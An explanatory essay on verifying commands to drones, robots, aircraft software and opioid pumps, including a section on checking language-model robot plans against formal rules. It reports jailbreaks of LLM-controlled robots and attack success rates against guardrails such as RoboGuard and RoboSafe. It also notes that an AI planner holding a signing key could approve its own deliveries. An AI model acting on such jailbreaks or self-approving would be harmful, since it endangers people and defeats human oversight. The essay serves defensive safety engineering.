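A camera would let a robot arm distinguish an empty table from one with a hand on it. The two knife deliveries, however, take place in the same surroundings. If $p$ stands for the purpose, the verdict on a command is $P(c,m,s,h,e,p)$, and for the knife

$$P(c,m,s,h,e,p_1)\ne P(c,m,s,h,e,p_2).$$

Even a check that measured the surroundings $e$ perfectly would therefore get one of the two cases wrong.

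Even a sensor that could read minds would not always reveal whether a knife will be used in an attack. It could settle the sister's case, since an intention is arguably a state of somebody's brain and so part of the surroundings. But the brother might instead order the knife himself, to cook with, and attack his neighbour after a quarrel a week later. Nobody intends the attack on the day of the flight, so there is no intention for a sensor to detect. At best, somebody could estimate how likely an attack is.

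A worst-case check covering every possible purpose would refuse the knife and most other parcels, since a burglar can also use a phone or a screwdriver.

### Purposes that behaviour can rule out

Hospitals have a similar problem with medical records. Under the US health privacy law HIPAA, a doctor may open a patient's record only for certain purposes, such as treatment or billing, but an auditor sees only that the doctor opened it. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011) concludes that the auditor can sometimes rule a purpose out but can never be sure what the purpose was, because a doctor may do exactly the same things for different reasons.

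In their method, an action is for a purpose if it is part of a plan to achieve it. The auditor needs a model of which actions are possible, what they are likely to lead to and how well each serves the purpose. From this model, a program calculates the set $\mathrm{opt}(p)$ of best plans for a purpose $p$. If $\sigma(q)$ is the action that plan $\sigma$ prescribes in situation $q$, an action $a$ can be for $p$ only if

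$$\sigma(q)=a\quad\text{for some }\sigma\in\mathrm{opt}(p).$$

For example, suppose a doctor sends a patient's record to a practice that works only with X-rays. If the doctor hasn't taken an X-ray yet, the practice has no use for the record, so the transfer can't be for treatment.

A drone can run a simple test of this kind. If a clinic permits its drone to fly only to deliver medicine, and the thrust it needs to hover shows that it took off empty, the drone's own data are enough to rule out a delivery. A test of the route is less reliable. If the direct route is 3 km long and the command specifies a 5 km route, no best plan for the delivery includes the detour, unless a storm missing from the model has closed the direct route. The method also relies on people planning rationally, so a careless pilot can be mistaken for a dishonest one.

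The method cannot distinguish the two knife deliveries, because the best plan for equipping a cook and the best plan for arming an attacker include the same flight. Tschantz and colleagues also designed it mainly for audits after the event, when it is often easier to tell what somebody was trying to do, whereas a drone has to decide before take-off.

### The contents, the sender and the request

There may still be evidence of a command's purpose outside the flight itself. The drone can estimate the parcel's weight from the load on its motors, but weight doesn't distinguish a knife from a set of spoons. An X-ray scanner at the depot could find the knife and attach a signed label that the drone can read. The drone's check would then depend on the assumption that nobody has opened the parcel since the scan.

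Even a complete list of a delivery's contents may show little about its purpose. Smugglers have used drones to drop watches, game consoles and flavoured drink powder into prisons in South Carolina, according to Mint's *US prisons see a surge in drone deliveries*. Asharq Al-Awsat's *«الدرون» تفتح باب تهريب الممنوعات إلى السجون البريطانية* reports a similar list from the British chief inspector of prisons, including the diabetes drug Ozempic, a hair-loss treatment, phone chargers and industrial glue. All are ordinary goods outside prison. A ban on knife deliveries would cover fewer goods but would still be crude. If one in 100,000 leads to an attack, the ban stops 99,999 harmless deliveries for each harmful one.

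A drone or depot with access to a register can also easily look up the sender's record, but the record only describes past conduct. A first-time offender passes the check, as does anyone using another person's account, while someone with an old conviction can't send a gift. Suppose 10 parcels in a million are for a harmful purpose, and the register flags 99% of their senders but also 1% of other senders. Blocking every flagged sender would then stop about 10 harmful parcels and 10,000 harmless ones.

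The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) has proposed vetting the people who run delivery drones rather than the customers. According to *Securing the Skies* (2025), a summary of the proposal by the law firm Crowell & Moring, supervisors, flight coordinators and people who load parcels unescorted would have to pass a check against criminal, immigration and intelligence databases. Delivery companies would also need a TSA-approved security programme, which might include screening cargo for dangerous items. Vetting reduces the risk that an employee tampers with a parcel, but an honest employee can still load the sister's knife without knowing what it is for.

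Operators objected to the plan. The delivery company Zipline called the requirements "either redundant or wrong-sized", and DoorDash complained that couriers in cars, on bikes and on foot face no similar requirements (DroneXL, 2025). The aviation authority's final rule for drones that fly beyond the pilot's sight was still under federal review in early December 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

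An order may also come with a request in words. A language model can read the request and refuse it if it mentions a harmful aim, but the sister can write "for my brother, who loves cooking" in both versions of the story. The model may also refuse a harmless order, such as a "murder weapon" for an amateur play. A rule against violent wording would probably stop few harmless deliveries, but it would miss any sender who leaves the violent words out. If the command comes from another program, there may be no request to read.

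### Malicious use of robots

Robots that run on language models sometimes carry out even openly harmful requests. In *Embodied AI*, a survey of the risks from AI systems that act in the physical world, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) treat deliberate harm separately from accidents. They see the immediate danger in products already on the market, such as AI-controlled four-legged robots and driving assistants. Like other systems built on language models, these can be jailbroken, which means a user gets the model to ignore its safety training. Perlo and colleagues warn that malicious users could make such machines do irreversible harm, for instance by steering them into people. Researchers have also induced robots to accept harmful deliveries.

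Better training might make robots refuse more of these requests. A collision filter could also stop a robot before it hits somebody, because the person is in view whatever the reason for the command. Robey and colleagues want robots to take this kind of context into account, but it doesn't help with a parcel whose sender gives an innocent reason.

Perlo and colleagues say that existing policies for industrial robots and autonomous vehicles are insufficient. They recommend mandatory testing and certification, and clearer rules on who is liable for harm. A test before sale can show how often a robot refuses openly harmful requests, but it can't show what a later customer will want from the robot.

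### Drone flights to prisons

The destination is stronger evidence of purpose when few people have a good reason to send a drone there. British law applies this reasoning to prisons. Before January 2024, police could act only if they had evidence of smuggling. Since then, flying a drone within 400 m of a prison has been an offence in itself, according to *Anti-drone no fly zones to combat prison smuggling*, a government press release. The offence now depends on the drone's position instead of its purpose, and a drone with a position fix and a current map can check whether it is inside the restricted area.

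The new rule also covers flights unrelated to the prison. If the prison grounds are a circle with a radius of 200 m, the zone covers about 1 km² outside them. In a town with 4,000 residents per square kilometre, about 4,000 people could not receive parcels by drone. The prison service can issue exemptions to operators who apply with a good reason to fly there.

Official figures give only a rough idea of how much smuggling there is. HMPPS (2026), the prison and probation service for England and Wales, recorded 1,497 drone incidents in the year to March 2026, 13% fewer than the 1,712 the year before. An incident is a sighting by staff, not a delivery. A drone that only takes photographs counts, several drones seen at the same time count once, and a drone that nobody sees doesn't count. HMPPS warns that an increase may only reflect more focused reporting. The government refused, for security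 reasons, to tell a member of parliament what proportion of the 1,712 incidents involved drugs or weapons (Parallel Parliament, *Prisons*, 2026).

The U.S. Federal Bureau of Prisons reported 23 drone incidents in 2018 and 479 in 2024, according to Fox News' *U.S. prisons battle evolving drone technology used to smuggle contraband to inmates*. The bureau began formal tracking only in 2018, so better records may explain part of the increase. Mint reports that South Carolina counted 273 smuggling incidents at its 21 state prisons in 2025.

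Drone sightings increased between the financial years 2023–24 and 2024–25, the first full year of the British ban, according to the National Audit Office's *The costs of tackling drug harms in prisons* (2026). The pilot can be fined under the law, but the drone can still fly, so the ban mainly makes prosecution easier.

Software in the drone could stop some of these flights. Fortune reported that DJI's geofencing already covered prisons in 2015. In evidence to a UK House of Commons committee, a witness named geofencing among the safeguards against "inadvertent—if not malicious—users".

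DJI replaced its American no-fly zones with warnings in 2025, partly because its reviews held up legitimate flights. Even pilots with instant official approval had to apply to DJI and wait for an employee to unlock the zone. DJI says this delayed commercial work and, most seriously, public safety agencies on lifesaving missions. The company also insists that the system was always meant to educate pilots, not to enforce rules.

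Prisons therefore rely heavily on physical barriers, which work whatever the pilot intends. The British government is paying for steel grilles on up to 13,000 cell windows at 17 prisons, according to the press release *£35 million government funding boost to stop drones smuggling contraband into prisons* (2026). The Irish Times' *Despite battle against high-tech drone deliveries, prison contraband is on the rise* (2026) reports that drone incursions at Dublin's Wheatfield Prison fell by 73% after metal netting was installed. The Irish figures also suggest that gangs are returning to older smuggling methods.

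### Approvals in place of intentions

A barrier suits a place that should receive no drones at all. Where most deliveries are legitimate, institutions usually ask somebody to vouch for the purpose. In export control, for example, the buyer of a machine tool that could make parts for either cars or missiles may have to sign an end-use declaration, which states what the tool is for. A drone could demand a similar document before take-off:

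| Approval | What the drone can verify | What may still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| End-use declaration | The buyer signed a statement about the intended use. | The buyer lies, or later resells the goods. |
| User licence | The sender holds a valid licence. | The licence holder misuses it or lets somebody else use it. |
| Prescription | A registered doctor signed for this drug and this patient. | The patient deceived the doctor or sells the tablets. |
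| Second person's approval | Two different people's keys signed the request. | The second person signs without looking, or both are in on the plan. |

The drone can verify such an approval with a digital signature. The approver's computer uses a secret key to sign a short statement, such as "parcel 4711, medicine, for this address, today". The drone checks the signature with the matching public key, the parcel number against the seal, and the date against its clock. It also checks its history to see whether it has already used the approval. This check is local, apart from the premises about the seal, the clock and the key. It proves that somebody with the secret key signed the statement, but not that the statement is true. The same limit applies to a DNA synthesiser that accepts only approved orders.

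A second approval can reduce the number of harmful deliveries if the two people judge independently. Suppose each stops 90% of harmful requests. One harmful request in 100 gets through if they judge independently, but one in 10 does if the second person signs whatever the first has signed. The drone receives two valid signatures in either case, so it can't tell how carefully either person checked the request.

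Logs and liability take effect after the flight. Most drones in the United States must broadcast an identification signal called Remote ID, which DJI compares to a licence plate. It can help investigators link a flight to its operator, and a log can show who approved it. In England and Wales, a joint operation by police and the prison service has led to more than 200 arrests over drone smuggling. ABC News' *12 charged with allegedly using drones to smuggle contraband into prisons* (2026) reports charges over an alleged conspiracy involving ten US federal prisons. The prospect of arrest may deter a sender who expects investigators to trace the parcel, but it doesn't stop a flight that has already begun.

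If an AI system plans the deliveries and can also use the signing key, it can approve its own requests, and every signature will pass the drone's check. The key therefore has to be held by a person whose signature the AI system can't produce. That person still has to find out what the parcel is for, and may have little evidence beyond the AI system's own explanation.

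## How do permitted commands add up to harm?

A series of permitted commands can do harm that none of them would do alone, even if a drone checks that somebody has approved each delivery or a motor drive checks that each movement stays within its limits. The effects may build up in the machine itself or in something outside it, such as a patient's blood, or the commands may arrive in the wrong order. Each of these three cases needs a different check. The harm can be considerable. In the Aurora test of 2007, researchers in the United States damaged a large generator using only remote commands.

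### Small movements that add up in the machine

On the Boeing 737 MAX, a program called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor measured a high angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. It did this by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. In October 2018, a sensor that read about 21° too high triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. MCAS also acted on a wrong sensor reading before an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157 people.

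In late 2012, when Boeing first assessed the risk of an unwanted activation, MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6°. In March 2016, Boeing raised the maximum to 2.5° at low speed but hardly changed it at high speed. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigation of the Lion Air crash, Boeing kept the hazard rating at "major". Only the two higher ratings would have required more detailed failure analyses. The report gives conflicting accounts of the tests behind this decision. Boeing's assessment records a simulator test of the full movement at low speed, but KNKT concludes that no simulator test went as far as 2.5°.

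The FAA (2020) explains that each MCAS command moved the stabiliser by a set amount, regardless of the stabiliser's current position. The pilots could turn the stabiliser back with switches on the control wheel, but releasing the switches reset MCAS, and five seconds later it could act again. Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one, assuming that the pilots would fully undo each movement.

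Suppose MCAS turns the stabiliser 2.5° nose-down each time it activates, and the pilots turn it back by only 2°. Each round leaves the stabiliser another 0.5° nose-down. After ten rounds it is 5° out of position, twice as far as one activation could move it.

On the Lion Air flight, the captain corrected the activations well enough to keep the stabiliser more than 5° from the nose-down end of its range. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. The pull on the control column reached 103 pounds (about 460 N), above the 75 pounds that the rules allow for short two-handed efforts, and the crew could no longer hold their altitude. A day earlier, another crew with the same problem in the same aircraft had switched off the stabiliser's electric motor, adjusted the stabiliser by hand and landed safely.

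A limit of 2.5° on each movement would have permitted all of these commands. A limit on the stabiliser's position can stop them, and the aircraft can enforce it because it measures that position. (Motor drives offer the same choice between Safely Limited Increment and Safely Limited Position.) Boeing's corrected software stops MCAS if the stabiliser passes a reference position, so that the pilots can still control the nose with the column alone. MCAS can now act only once each time the measured angle becomes high, and it ignores the angle sensors if they differ by more than 5.5°.

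The position limit restricts the damage from a wrong nose-down command, though it doesn't establish that a command is right. Choosing the limit still requires analyzing the whole aircraft, because the displacement that pilots can counter depends on flight conditions such as speed. On the Lion Air flight, the faulty angle sensor also distorted the airspeed reading.

### Commands in the wrong order

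A batch reactor makes a chemical one load at a time. A catalyst starts or speeds up the reaction, and cooling water flows through a condenser to carry away the heat. Leveson (2004), in *Software System Safety*, gives the system-wide rule that water must be flowing whenever catalyst enters the reactor. She derives from it the rule that the software must always open the water valve before the catalyst valve. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, cites an accident at a British batch reactor in which every component, including the software, worked as specified.

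A check of the command "open the catalyst valve" alone can't enforce either rule, because the command is right only once the water is flowing. The check needs memory, like the security automaton that stores whether a guard is open.

In linear temporal logic, let $w$ mean that the water valve is open and $c$ that the catalyst valve is open. For one batch, the software rule is

$$\neg c\ \mathcal{W}\ w,$$

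which means that the catalyst valve stays closed until the water valve opens, or forever if it never does. A stricter rule is

$$\square\,(c\rightarrow w),$$

which means that at every moment, if the catalyst valve is open, so is the water valve.

The difference matters if the program opens the water valve, closes it again and then opens the catalyst valve. This sequence satisfies the first rule, because the water valve opened first, but it breaks the second. To enforce the second rule, a monitor has to store the state of both valves and block opening the catalyst valve while the water valve is closed, and closing the water valve while the catalyst valve is open.

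The system's rule concerns water, but even the second rule checks only valves. The water valve can be open with nothing flowing through it if somebody has shut the supply pipe further up. It may also be barely open when an unrelated alarm makes the program freeze all its settings. A flow meter fixes this if the monitor requires a minimum flow before it permits any catalyst. But if the water fails after the catalyst has gone in, closing the catalyst valve doesn't stop the reaction, so the reactor needs a second source of cooling or another way to end it.

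A rule about order also fails if nobody knows whether the first step has happened. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open because the crew member who should have closed them was asleep. The captain couldn't see the doors from the wheelhouse and had no indicator light for them. Water flooded the car deck, and 193 people died. A sister ship had once crossed safely with its doors open, and Leveson lists other contributing conditions, including shallow water and the ship's speed. An interlock with a sensor on the doors could have kept the ship from leaving until they were closed, without any information about the sea.

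### Doses that add up in a patient

Hospitals use pumps that let patients give themselves morphine or another opioid by pressing a button, which is called patient-controlled analgesia (PCA). After each dose, the button has no effect for a set time, called the lockout interval. With doses of 1 mg and a lockout of six minutes, a patient can receive 10 mg an hour, or about 40 mg in four hours, even though every dose passes the lockout check.

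A cap of 30 mg in four hours prevents this. A patient who presses the button as often as possible reaches the cap after about three hours, and the pump gives no more until the first dose is four hours old. The cap requires a record of deliveries, which pumps already keep. Auckland DHB's *Patient Controlled Intravenous Analgesia* (2022), a guideline from a New Zealand health board, describes a history function that shows the doses demanded and received in the past hour, in the past 24 hours or since the pump started.

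The cap can take effect under some published settings but not others. The table compares two reference sites for clinicians, GlobalRPh's *PCA* and FPnotebook, with two university guidelines, UCSF's *Patient-Controlled Analgesia (PCA)* and Loyola University Chicago's *Guidelines for Adult Patients Intravenous PCA Orders*. Where a source gives a usual range for the lockout, the table uses the shortest time. For Loyola, it also uses the highest dose and cap.

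| Source | Morphine dose and lockout | Most that the button can deliver in four hours | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalRPh | 1 mg, 6 minutes | 40 mg | 30 mg in four hours |
| FPnotebook | 1 mg, 6 minutes | 40 mg | 10 mg in one hour |
| UCSF | 1 mg, 10 minutes | 24 mg | 10 mg in one hour |
| Loyola University Chicago | 3 mg, 8 minutes | 90 mg | 70 mg in four hours |

FPnotebook's cap equals the most that the lockout already allows, so it makes a difference only if the pump also runs the optional background infusion. At UCSF's settings, the button alone can deliver at most 6 mg an hour. The cap there also includes any extra doses from staff, and one extra dose of 4 mg brings the total to exactly 10 mg.

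The pump counts what it delivers, but the danger to the patient comes from the drug in the body, which can slow breathing until it stops. If a pump delivers a drug at a steady rate $r$ and the body removes a fraction $k$ of it per hour, the amount in the body after $t$ hours is

$$A(t)=\frac rk\left(1-e^{-kt}\right).$$

Suppose a pump gives two patients 10 mg of a drug an hour for four hours and counts 40 mg for each. If the first patient's body removes half of the drug every three hours and the second's takes six hours to remove half, 26 mg remain in the first patient at the end and 32 mg in the second.

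The pump also has no record of drugs from elsewhere. If a nurse injects another 10 mg of morphine, a pump with a cap of 30 mg still delivers its full 30 mg, and the patient receives the 40 mg that the cap was meant to prevent. The pump can't measure tolerance either, and someone who has taken opioids for months may need an amount that would be dangerous for a patient who has never had one. GlobalRPh's cap for patients new to opioids is 0.3 mg per kilogram of body weight, up to a maximum of 30 mg, so a 60 kg patient would get at most 18 mg in four hours. But staff have to enter the right cap, so the check depends on their knowing the patient's weight and tolerance.

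A review at the University of Minnesota Medical Center found that 8% of patients on patient-controlled analgesia pumps had severe respiratory depression (dangerously weak breathing) in the first half of 2004. Of those affected, 85% had never had opioid therapy before, according to *Implementation of standard order sets for patient-controlled analgesia*. That suggests a lack of tolerance was the cause only if clearly less than 85% of all patients on the pumps were new to opioids. The figures also don't show how many of the patients had received a second opioid.

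The hospital responded with separate standard orders for patients new to opioids and patients tolerant of them, both with a ten-minute lockout. At 1 mg per dose, this cuts the possible total over four hours from 40 to 24 mg. Some staff feared that the change would leave patients in more pain. A worst-case check would sharpen this conflict, because a pump that had to allow for the most sensitive patient, who might also have taken another opioid, could hardly deliver anything.

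Nurses therefore check the drug's effect as well as the dose. The University of Toledo's hospital guideline *Patient controlled analgesia* has them measure breathing rate, exhaled carbon dioxide and sedation. They call the doctor at ten breaths a minute or fewer. Below eight, or if the patient can't be woken, they give naloxone, which reverses the effect of opioids. A pump connected to a breathing sensor could stop by itself when breathing slows too much, even if some of the opioids came from another source.

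Permitted commands can sometimes add up to harm without any buildup that a sensor could measure. A workshop's milling machine might make a dozen metal parts for a customer, all harmless until someone assembles them into a weapon. The same parts might also fit a harmless machine, so whether making them is safe depends on what they are for. If the customer splits the order among several workshops, no single machine has a record of all the parts.

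### When checking each command is enough

Let $S$ be the set of permitted states, $C(s)$ the commands that a check permits in state $s$, and $f(s,c)$ the state that follows command $c$. If the device starts in $S$, checking each command is enough provided that

$$s\in S\ \text{ and }\ c\in C(s)\ \Rightarrow\ f(s,c)\in S.$$

A set of states $S$ is closed under the permitted commands if no permitted command takes the device from a state in $S$ to a state outside it. A device that starts in $S$ and receives only permitted commands then stays in $S$, by induction. The first state is in $S$, and if the device is in $S$ after $n$ commands, it is still there after the next one.

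The condition is also necessary for every state that the device can reach through permitted commands. If a permitted command takes the device from one of these states out of $S$, somebody can bring the device to that state and then send the command. The last command then causes harm even though every command in the series passes the check.

Suppose the pilots of an aircraft can counter a stabiliser displacement of up to 4°. Let $x$ be the current displacement and $\delta$ a further movement, both in degrees. The check $\delta\le2.5$ fails the closure condition because it permits a movement from 2° to 4.5°, which is more than the pilots can counter. The check $x+\delta\le4$ meets the condition.

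Closure requires every permitted command to keep the device in $S$, because the device doesn't control which command arrives next. This is stricter than the condition for the invariant sets used for keep-out zones, which need only one safe command in each state.

The pump fails the condition because other people can change the patient's state. If $e$ is an event outside the device, such as a nurse's injection, the next state becomes $f(s,c,e)$, and closure has to hold for every $e$ considered possible. If these events include an injection of another opioid with no limit on the dose, closure is impossible even for a pump that delivers nothing, because the injection alone could cause an overdose. An engineer can restore closure only by assuming a limit on what the patient receives from other sources.

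A cumulative budget is a simple way to achieve closure. Each command uses up some of the budget, and the device refuses any command that would use more than what is left. The energy tanks that limit a robot's motors work this way. A budget protects people only if the commands together can't do more harm than their total use of the budget accounts for. For instance, opioids and some sedatives both slow breathing, so two pumps could each stay within their own budget while the combination endangers the patient. The pumps would need a joint budget that also accounts for the drugs' combined effect.

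### How a counter loses track

A budget also works only if the device correctly records how much of it has been used. Before Boeing corrected MCAS, each reset allowed another full movement, regardless of the earlier ones. The new rule allows one activation per event, but an event ends when the measured angle becomes low again, so a faulty sensor that jumped between high and low readings could start a new event each time. The limit on the stabiliser's position doesn't have this weakness.

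Nurses at the University of Toledo clear the pump's totals at the end of every 12-hour shift. If this also erased the record of doses counted toward the pump's four-hour cap, a patient who had received 30 mg between 4 and 7 p.m. could receive another 10 mg by 8 p.m. A cap that applied to fixed blocks of time, such as noon to 4 p.m. and 4 to 8 p.m., would allow a similar excess across each boundary. The pump therefore has to count the doses from the past four hours before giving another.

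A power cut can erase the count too. After a restart, a sensor can measure the stabiliser's position again, but the pump has no sensor for the morphine already in the patient. It has to record each dose in permanent memory and needs a clock that runs while the power is off. If the record is lost anyway, the cautious response is to assume the patient has already had the full amount allowed, which could leave them without pain relief for four hours.

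Small errors can make a counter fail even if it is never reset. If a pump rounds each dose to the nearest 0.1 mg when recording it, a 0.04 mg dose counts as zero, and a thousand such doses deliver 40 mg without using any of the budget. Rounding every dose up prevents this, but the pump then stops too early.

Sensors can drift in the same way. If an arm calculates its position by adding up speed readings that are each wrong by 0.1 mm/s, the result can be off by 36 cm after an hour, though no single reading looks suspicious. Recalibration helps only if it uses a fixed reference. If technicians accept any shift of up to 1 mm from the previous calibration, twenty calibrations can move the arm's zero point by 2 cm. Comparing the zero point with a mark on the base would reveal the error as soon as it exceeded 1 mm.

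## Can robot plans written by language models be checked against formal rules?

Rules for a household robot are vaguer than rules for a batch reactor, where the engineer knows every valve that a rule has to mention. When asked in 2009 whether they could build Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics into a real machine, roboticists objected that the laws "are in English – how the heck do you program that?", according to *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025). Large language models can now translate English into formal languages, and they also write the plans that many experimental robots follow. A plan is a list of steps such as "open the fridge", each of which later becomes many motor commands. Developers have therefore started to use a language model to turn the rules into logic and ordinary software to check the plans against them.

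### From a sentence to an automaton

One rule that Yang, Raman and colleagues, in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, gave to a simulated household robot was that it must close the fridge if it has ever opened it. If $o$ means that the fridge is open, the rule in linear temporal logic is

$$\square\,(o\rightarrow\Diamond\neg o),$$

which means that whenever the fridge is open, it is closed at some later point.

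A program converts this formula into an automaton with two states, "nothing to close" and "fridge to be closed". A plan may end only in the first state. The program also needs a description of how each step changes $o$. Suppose the task is to put salmon into the fridge and a language model proposes this plan:

| Step | Is the fridge open afterwards? | State of the automaton |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the kitchen | no | nothing to close |
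| Pick up the salmon | no | nothing to close |
| Open the fridge | yes | fridge to be closed |
| Put the salmon in the fridge | yes | fridge to be closed |
| Stop | yes | fridge to be closed |

The automaton rejects the plan because it ends in the wrong state. Adding "close the fridge" before the last step repairs it.

The rule is a liveness property, so a monitor watching an endless run could never detect a violation. A finished plan has a last step, so the program can check whether the plan has satisfied the rule by then. If a rule only forbids something, such as running the microwave with metal inside, the program can reject the plan at the first step that breaks the rule, because that step puts the automaton in a state from which it can't reach an accepting state.

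The check assumes that each step has its intended effect. The repaired plan still passes if a bottle sticks out and keeps the fridge door from shutting.

### Formulas that an expert has checked

The 2023 "safety chip" of Yang and colleagues checks each step of a robot's plan against formal rules. A designer writes the rules in English, GPT-4 translates them into temporal logic, and an expert checks the formulas. The robot's planner, also GPT-4, then proposes one step at a time. The chip blocks any step that would make it impossible to end the plan in a permitted state. A language model explains the problem, for example that the robot tried to enter the bathroom before the living room, and the planner tries again.

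The team tested the chip on 20 tasks in VirtualHome, a household simulator, with one to five rules per task. Some rules concerned only the order in which the robot entered rooms, and others concerned objects. When the planner received the rules only as part of its instructions, it completed every task but obeyed the rules just 56% of the time. With the chip and unchecked formulas, the robot obeyed the room rules 84% of the time and the object rules 94%. With checked formulas, it obeyed both kinds every time.

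Unchecked formulas also blocked steps that the rules allowed. The robot completed 76% of the tasks with room rules when using unchecked formulas and 98% when using formulas checked by an expert.

A real four-legged Spot robot had to follow up to ten rules at once. The planner that had the rules only in its instructions obeyed them 34% of the time, and never when there were more than five. The robot with the chip always obeyed them and completed 98% of its tasks. In three further tests where the task required breaking a rule, the chip made the robot give up, while planners without it went ahead.

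For the Spot tests, Yang and colleagues assumed that the checked formulas were correct and that nothing would fail mechanically. The chip got its facts about objects from the simulator or from a scan of the room. If the formulas and facts are correct, the automaton cannot let a violation through, so the perfect score mainly confirms that the software works. The more informative result is that the robot still completed nearly all of its tasks.

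The expert is harder to replace than the software. Yang and colleagues cite research showing that even experts find checking a formula easier than writing one, but the owner of a household robot probably can't do either.

### How often models mistranslate a rule

Language models newer than GPT-4 still make mistakes. In *SENTINEL*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave language models safety rules in English and compared the formulas the models wrote with reference formulas. Two formulas are equivalent if no sequence of events satisfies one and violates the other. A program tests this by combining the automaton for each formula with the automaton for the other's negation and searching for a sequence that both accept.

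In the latest version of the paper, DeepSeek-V3.1 produced an equivalent formula for 84.5% of the rules, Claude Opus 4.7 for 76.4% and GPT-5.5 for 71.4%. Small models that could run on a robot's own computer did far worse, with Llama-3.1-8B at 1.2%.

None of the three large models made grammatical errors, so a syntax check would not have found any of their wrong formulas. Suppose a model translates the fridge rule as

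$$o\rightarrow\Diamond\neg o.$$

Without the "always" operator, the formula applies only to the first moment of the plan. The fridge is closed then, so the formula is true whatever the robot does later, and the automaton accepts every plan. Other mistakes make a rule too strict, so the automaton rejects some harmless plans. The equivalence rate counts both kinds of error alike, so it doesn't measure how many of the wrong formulas would allow dangerous plans.

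Zhan and colleagues built their reference formulas by filling in templates with the objects in each scene. Ordinary users' sentences may be less regular and harder to translate.

### General rules and a map of the scene

No fixed formula can express "do not harm anyone", because the places a robot must avoid depend on who is there. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a system that therefore writes new formulas as the robot's map changes. The map is a graph whose nodes are regions and objects. Its connections show which regions the robot can drive between and which objects it can reach from each region.

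RoboGuard works in two stages:

1. A language model receives the map, a description of the robot and three general rules, which are to respect privacy, not to harm anyone physically and to avoid potentially hazardous areas. It reasons step by step about how each rule applies and writes a formula. If somebody is standing in region 2, the result might be $\square\,\neg\,\text{goto(region 2)}$. This model never receives the user's instructions, so a user can't talk it out of the rules.
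2. Ordinary software converts the planner's proposal into a sequence of symbols and runs it through the automaton for the combined formulas. If the automaton accepts the sequence, the robot follows the plan unchanged. Otherwise, RoboGuard replaces the plan with one derived from the safety formulas.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the second stage always yields a plan that is safe "as determined by the safety specifications", whatever the planner proposed. They add that safety therefore depends on whether the formulas match what the designer meant.

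The researchers tested RoboGuard with GPT-4o in both roles, using 70 harmful instructions in each of three types of simulated environment. With prompts designed to defeat its safety training, the planner alone complied in 92.3% of cases. Adding RoboGuard reduced this to 2.3%, or about 5 of 210 attempts, and the robot still carried out all the harmless tasks. The abstract of the version that a robotics journal accepted in February 2026 reports "below 3%". That figure doesn't cover the hardest test, in which attackers with access to the internal state of both RoboGuard and the map succeeded in 5.2% of attempts.

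On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard stopped all 35 harmful instructions that got past the planner's own training. Thirty-five attempts are too few to rule out that several per cent of such instructions would also get past RoboGuard.

Because the theorem covers the second stage, the remaining failures came from formulas that the language model got wrong or never wrote. Some of the missing rules were complicated, and others required the model to recognise, for instance, that a hammer can be a weapon. The theorem applies equally with or without step-by-step reasoning, but when the researchers removed that reasoning, the success rate of attacks in one set of tests rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. It reached 25.7% when they also made the model's output more random, which doesn't affect the theorem either.

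A formula can also cover only what is on the map. In one real-world test, the robot was told to find a person and drive into them. The map showed no people at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore without adding a rule. Once the robot detected someone, RoboGuard wrote a formula that kept the robot away from them. If the mapping software had labelled the person as a coat stand, RoboGuard might not have written one. Ravichandran and colleagues list the need for an accurate map as the first limitation of their method. They also expect larger maps and longer lists of rules to make the language model's task harder.

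### Tests that a model writes for each step

*RoboSafe* (2025) describes a system in which a language model translates rules into short Python tests while the robot works. Before each step, Gemini 2.5 Flash examines the camera image and writes a test, such as one that checks whether the robot is holding a knife, a fork or a hammer. If the test detects a danger, the system blocks the step.

At the start of a task, the model also writes rules about the order of steps. For example, the robot may have to take a fork out of the microwave before switching it on, or switch off the stove within two steps of switching it on. If the plan breaks one of these rules, the system inserts the missing step. Because the stove rule has a step limit, the system can detect that the stove has been left on while the task is still running.

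The researchers compared this system with other guardrails on robots controlled by GPT-4o in AI2-THOR, another household simulator. The averages over three planning methods were:

| Guardrail | Dangerous tasks carried out | Harmless tasks completed | Safe plans for tasks with rules about order |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 96.2% | 10.0% |
| AgentSpec (rules written by people) | 66.2% | 91.2% | 9.3% |
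| ThinkSafe (a model judges each step) | 7.6% | 24.1% | 6.0% |
| RoboSafe | 4.8% | 89.0% | 36.7% |

The fixed rules rarely got in the way but missed most dangers. ThinkSafe stopped most dangerous tasks, at the price of three-quarters of the harmless ones. RoboSafe did better than either overall, though its result for rules about order is still poor. (A plan can fail that last test because a guardrail blocked a harmless step, so the other 63.3% were not all dangerous.)

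Nobody checks RoboSafe's tests before they run. The system stores any test that executes without errors for later use, even if the test is wrong. For example, it would store a test that checks for forks in the microwave but not spoons. The experiments therefore provide evidence about how well one language model writes such tests in one simulator, not a proof about the robot.

### A rule that combines a command with a sensor

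For a walking robot, a rule can refer to numbers instead of names. Rodríguez and Sánchez, in *SafeTap*, a conference paper from 2026, use the rule

$$\square\,(\text{terrain}=\text{slippery}\rightarrow\text{speed}\le3)$$

for a simulated four-legged robot. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, turns an instruction such as "gallop forward quickly" into a string of 17 bits with fixed fields for speed, gait, turning and so on. A second string of 20 bits contains readings such as terrain, slope, obstacle distance and battery level. The speed field has 16 levels, from 0 to 15, so the 3 in the rule is a level and not a speed in metres per second.

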